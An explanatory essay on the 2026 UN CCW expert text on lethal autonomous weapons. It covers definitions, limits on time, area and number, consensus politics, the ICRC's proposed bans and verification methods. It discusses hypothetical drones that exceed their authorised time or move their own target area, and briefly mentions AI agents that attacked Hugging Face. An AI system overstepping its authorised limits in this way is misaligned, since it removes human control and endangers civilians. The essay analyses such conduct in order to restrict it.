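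In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told a Group of Governmental Experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its elements on 4 September 2026. The Convention's Seventh Review Conference, which closed on 21 November, gave the group until 2028 to develop an instrument and again did not decide whether it would be binding.

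### Which weapons does the text cover?

The *Rolling text* (2025), the 18 December draft by the GGE on LAWS, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand, so the description would cover the harbour system.

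The group was still revising this paragraph on its last day. Before the group adopted it, In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, and that neither a weapon's purpose nor its main function matters, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The group had considered proposals for a test based on purpose and had not adopted them. The US directive sorts weapons partly by intended use, so a drone like the Altius can count as semi-autonomous under that directive and still probably fall under the Geneva text.

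In den Bosch also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. The ten tanks that scattered before the drone swarm arrived were such a group. "Any tank of this model" is a class, and under both the Geneva and US positions, a weapon that chooses targets within a class remains covered.

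The description requires a weapon, and the Convention deals only with conventional ones. The text would therefore probably not cover AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face unless they controlled a weapon.

### Limits on targets, time, area and number

The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures by which states "should ensure" it. Four of these measures concern permission:

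- States limit the scale of an operation, including "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" that a weapon can undertake autonomously.
- Mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", and this includes changes through machine learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", "and/or" the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
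- The weapon operates within a "defined perimeter" and only against "military objects".

The harbour commander's permission set nearly the same limits: a type of boat, six hours, 10 km and four engagements. But the draft gives no figures, so a state could allow six hours or six weeks, provided that the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control the effects. The "and/or" would also allow a drone that nobody can recall, as long as it eventually destroys itself.

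The second measure directly addresses self-authorisation. Its weak point was the word "significantly", which was as open to dispute as "substantial" is in France's proposal. On 3 September, In den Bosch presented a revised draft that used "material" throughout. He explained that he found terms such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The adopted measure therefore probably depends on whether a change is material.

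That would be an improvement if "material" refers to what the weapon may now attack. A drone that moves its 5 km by 5 km square 2 km east adds 10 square kilometres of new ground, or 40% of the square, which is material on any reading. A shift of 50 metres adds 0.25 square kilometres, or 1%, but it matters more than the larger shift if a clinic stands on that strip.

Before the text was adopted without a vote, Türkiye recorded its own reading of the measure, now paragraph 36(d). It understands the paragraph to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised earlier, "including for self-protection and navigation". This is sound in general, because a commander who approved a range of shifts in advance has authorised them. Self-protection is a harder case, because a jammed drone that attacks the jammer is arguably protecting itself. Under Türkiye's reading, that attack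 would be allowed only if someone had included jammers in the drone's mission parameters before launch.

The draft's firmest relevant provision prohibits using weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. The draft uses "should" for the four measures. Türkiye added that even the paragraphs with "must" only reflect duties each state already has. *How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary on Articles of War, concludes that the group's final report does little more than reiterate existing law. This seems right about legal force, but no earlier rule of humanitarian law mentions a machine that changes its mission parameters, so an official reviewing a weapon would have something more specific to check.

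### What consensus did to the text

The Convention works by consensus, so one objecting state can block a decision. Objections led to the removal of a paragraph in the December draft, which said that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language. In den Bosch thought that replacing it with "should" might weaken existing obligations, so he removed the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss. Without the paragraph, the text does less to restrain a state that builds or exports an unlawful weapon but hasn't used it.

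According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It still called the agreement no minor feat. Because any state could have blocked the text, the agreement means that the states most likely to use these weapons accepted it too, and other states can now cite it to them.

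Before the parties agreed on a mandate in November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate. Yeni Şafak reports that conference president Julien Thöni said the parties settled on "develop" instead.

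The change of verb matters because a group can finish developing an instrument without anyone agreeing to be bound by it. The group may recommend a binding protocol, Anews reports, but the parties would need consensus again to adopt it. A government that wants no treaty therefore gave up little in November. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that the path to a binding instrument remained open. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026.

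The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution. According to the ICRC, 163 of the UN's 193 member states backed a resolution there in October that called for negotiating an instrument. The resolution is not binding and cannot change the Convention's mandate.

A majority of states could, however, start treaty talks outside the Convention. In the 1990s, many states thought Amended Protocol II was too weak on anti-personnel mines, so they negotiated the 1997 ban outside the Convention. The United States and Russia never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set much firmer limits on time and area, but it would bind only the states that joined. Russia has said that discussing the subject in another forum would be counterproductive.

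### The ICRC's proposals

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricts the rest. The first ban would cover weapons whose functioning and effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. ICRC lawyers are particularly concerned about machine learning that changes how a weapon works after it is activated. The second ban would cover weapons designed or used to target people.

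For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit their types of target and the duration, scale and area of their operation. It would also confine them to places without civilians or civilian objects and require human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation, or self-destruction where necessary. These limits overlap with those in the December draft but would be duties instead of recommendations.

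In August the ICRC accepted the group's latest draft as a basis for negotiations and proposed two additions. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would prohibit autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or that have a target profile representing people. The wording follows the treaty definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians, or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects police forces, armed groups and criminals to misuse these weapons once they exist.

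The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. As an example of the risk with other targets, the ICRC describes a bus that carried troops but has returned to civilian use before the strike. The ICRC points out that earlier versions of the experts' text contained this restriction. The December version has the looser phrase "military objects", and the July draft omitted the restriction.

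If the Kargu-2 drone did select its own targets in Libya, as disputed reports suggest, the first addition would have forbidden attacks on retreating fighters, and the second would have forbidden attacks on supply lorries that were military only through their use. The second would also create a problem for base defence. A hobby drone carrying a grenade is arguably military by use, so a treaty with this restriction might forbid an automatic system from shooting it down. The drafters could make an exception for uncrewed objects that are attacking, since the danger the ICRC describes arises mainly when people are inside or near the target.

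Neither addition is likely to be adopted under a consensus rule at present. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* describes a ban on anti-personnel systems as critical, with no solution expected in the near term.

### For and against a binding treaty

Austria argues for a treaty because separate national interpretations could undermine the law. The American, French and Chinese tests support this argument. A drone that moves its own boundary is subject to senior review in the United States, forbidden by policy in France and outside the ban China proposes. Austria also argues that more discussion will not resolve the issues the group failed to settle in three years. Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained that technology was developing faster than diplomacy.

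Many states already supported negotiating on the experts' text before the conference. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, counted over 70 states that were ready to do so in August, including 66 of the Convention's 128 parties. That would be a narrow majority in a vote but is far short of consensus. Britain regards the Convention as the right forum but did not join an earlier statement by 42 states in favour of negotiations. In September it asked for a mandate that could win broad support.

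Russia sees no convincing argument for new limits. In September it said that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It gave no evidence that the weapons can reduce harm. Letting each state choose its own methods is the weakest part of the argument, because a state could decide that a six-week permission covering a whole province was adequate control. Russia did support the experts' report and a new mandate for discussion.

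The United States may oppose a binding treaty partly because it could demand more human control than the US directive, which requires only appropriate human judgement. Türkiye also opposes one, and accepted the words "control and human judgment" only on the understanding that they do not require constant direct control.

A treaty could meet this concern by specifying results. For example, it could require a weapon to stop at its time limit without specifying whether a timer, an operator or an empty fuel tank stops it. But however it is worded, a treaty would take away a government's freedom to change its own rules later, which may be the more important objection. The United States was due to revise its directive in 2026.

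### Two drones that exceed their limits

Suppose two drones have permission to attack rocket launchers in the same 5 km by 5 km square until minute 30. The first keeps attacking and destroys a launcher in the square at minute 41. The second moves its square 2 km east at minute 20 and destroys a launcher there. Both launchers belong to the enemy, and nobody else is hurt.

| Text | Attack at minute 41 | Attack in the moved square | Legal force |
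|---|---|---|---|
| Existing humanitarian law | Not forbidden merely for being late | Not forbidden merely for being outside the square | Binding |
| Geneva text, in the December 2025 wording | Duration should have a limit, but no express ban on firing after it | The weapon should be unable to make such a change without a human | Not binding |
| ICRC's proposed treaty | Forbidden, if the drafters make the limit a duty to stop | Forbidden as outside the area limit, and perhaps as unpredictable | Binding on states that join |
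| First Committee resolution | Not covered | Not covered | Not binding |

Existing law is of little help because an enemy launcher is a military objective at minute 41, just as it was at minute 29. Any legal fault lies in the preparation. In the ICRC's view, the commander had to judge every strike the drone might make, but she had considered only one square and 30 minutes.

The December draft had no clause simply requiring a weapon to stop when its time limit expires. If the first drone's limit existed only in the commander's written order, the state failed to build in the recommended limit. If the drone had a timer that broke, the state had followed the recommendation, and the fault would lie in testing and reliability. The US directive does require the weapon to stop, in its clause on time and area. The United States therefore has a clearer rule at home than the draft did, but it opposes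 a treaty that could impose such a rule on every country.

The December draft fits the second drone better, provided no human intervened, but that condition is also unclear. Suppose an operator saw the message "search area updated" and did nothing. Lawyers could disagree about whether he had intervened by supervising or had merely watched. France's proposal avoids this dispute by requiring human validation, which an operator could not give by staying silent.

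The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would apply to the second drone only if its behaviour was hard to foresee. Software with a fixed rule to follow launchers for up to 2 km is predictable, so the limit on area would have to restrict this drone instead. One additional sentence could cover both drones by requiring a weapon to stop attacking when it reaches any authorised limit on time, area or number, unless a human renews or changes that limit first.

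### How could anyone verify a breach?

The Geneva text leaves verification to the state that used the weapon. The December draft requires "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law, and encourages states to voluntarily exchange practices on legal reviews. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, later shortened one of the last paragraphs to its essential points to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. Türkiye interprets the report as not requiring states to share source code or training data.

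Outsiders can often establish when and where a missile landed, but they do not know what the commander had permitted. A strike 41 minutes after launch is evidence of a breach only to someone who knows the limit was 30 minutes. States could partly solve this by publicly declaring a maximum time for each type of weapon. If a government declared that a certain drone never attacks more than 30 minutes after launch, timestamped video of the launch and the strike could prove a violation, as long as both showed the same drone. The limits for scattered mines are already public, so clearance teams can notice when far too many are still live after 120 days.

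A public maximum doesn't help much with the second drone, because commanders will not publish the coordinates of their search areas. A strike 2 km outside the square may also have a cause other than self-authorisation. Someone may have approved a change or mistyped a coordinate, or the enemy may have sent false navigation signals that made the drone calculate that it was inside its square. Investigators would need the order, the software and the log to determine the cause.

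A state could preserve evidence of a drone's orders and software without revealing either. Before each flight, the unit would run the order, the software and a long random number through a cryptographic hash function, which produces a short fingerprint. It would deposit only the fingerprint with a neutral body. The random number would prevent an enemy from testing likely orders against the fingerprint. After a disputed strike, the unit would show the originals in confidence to inspectors, who would recompute the fingerprint. A match would show that nobody had changed the order or the software file since the deposit, but the inspectors would also need a protected flight log to check that the drone had run that software.

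They could then test the software in a simulator, with launchers placed just outside the boundary. The number of runs matters. If the software crosses its boundary once in 500 flights on average, the chance that 300 simulated flights show no crossing is:

(499/500)³⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

Inspectors would need about 1,500 flights for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A simulator can run that many with the finished program, without its source code. Türkiye's condition would therefore not rule out such a test, though a government might still refuse to let foreigners examine a weapon it was using in a war.
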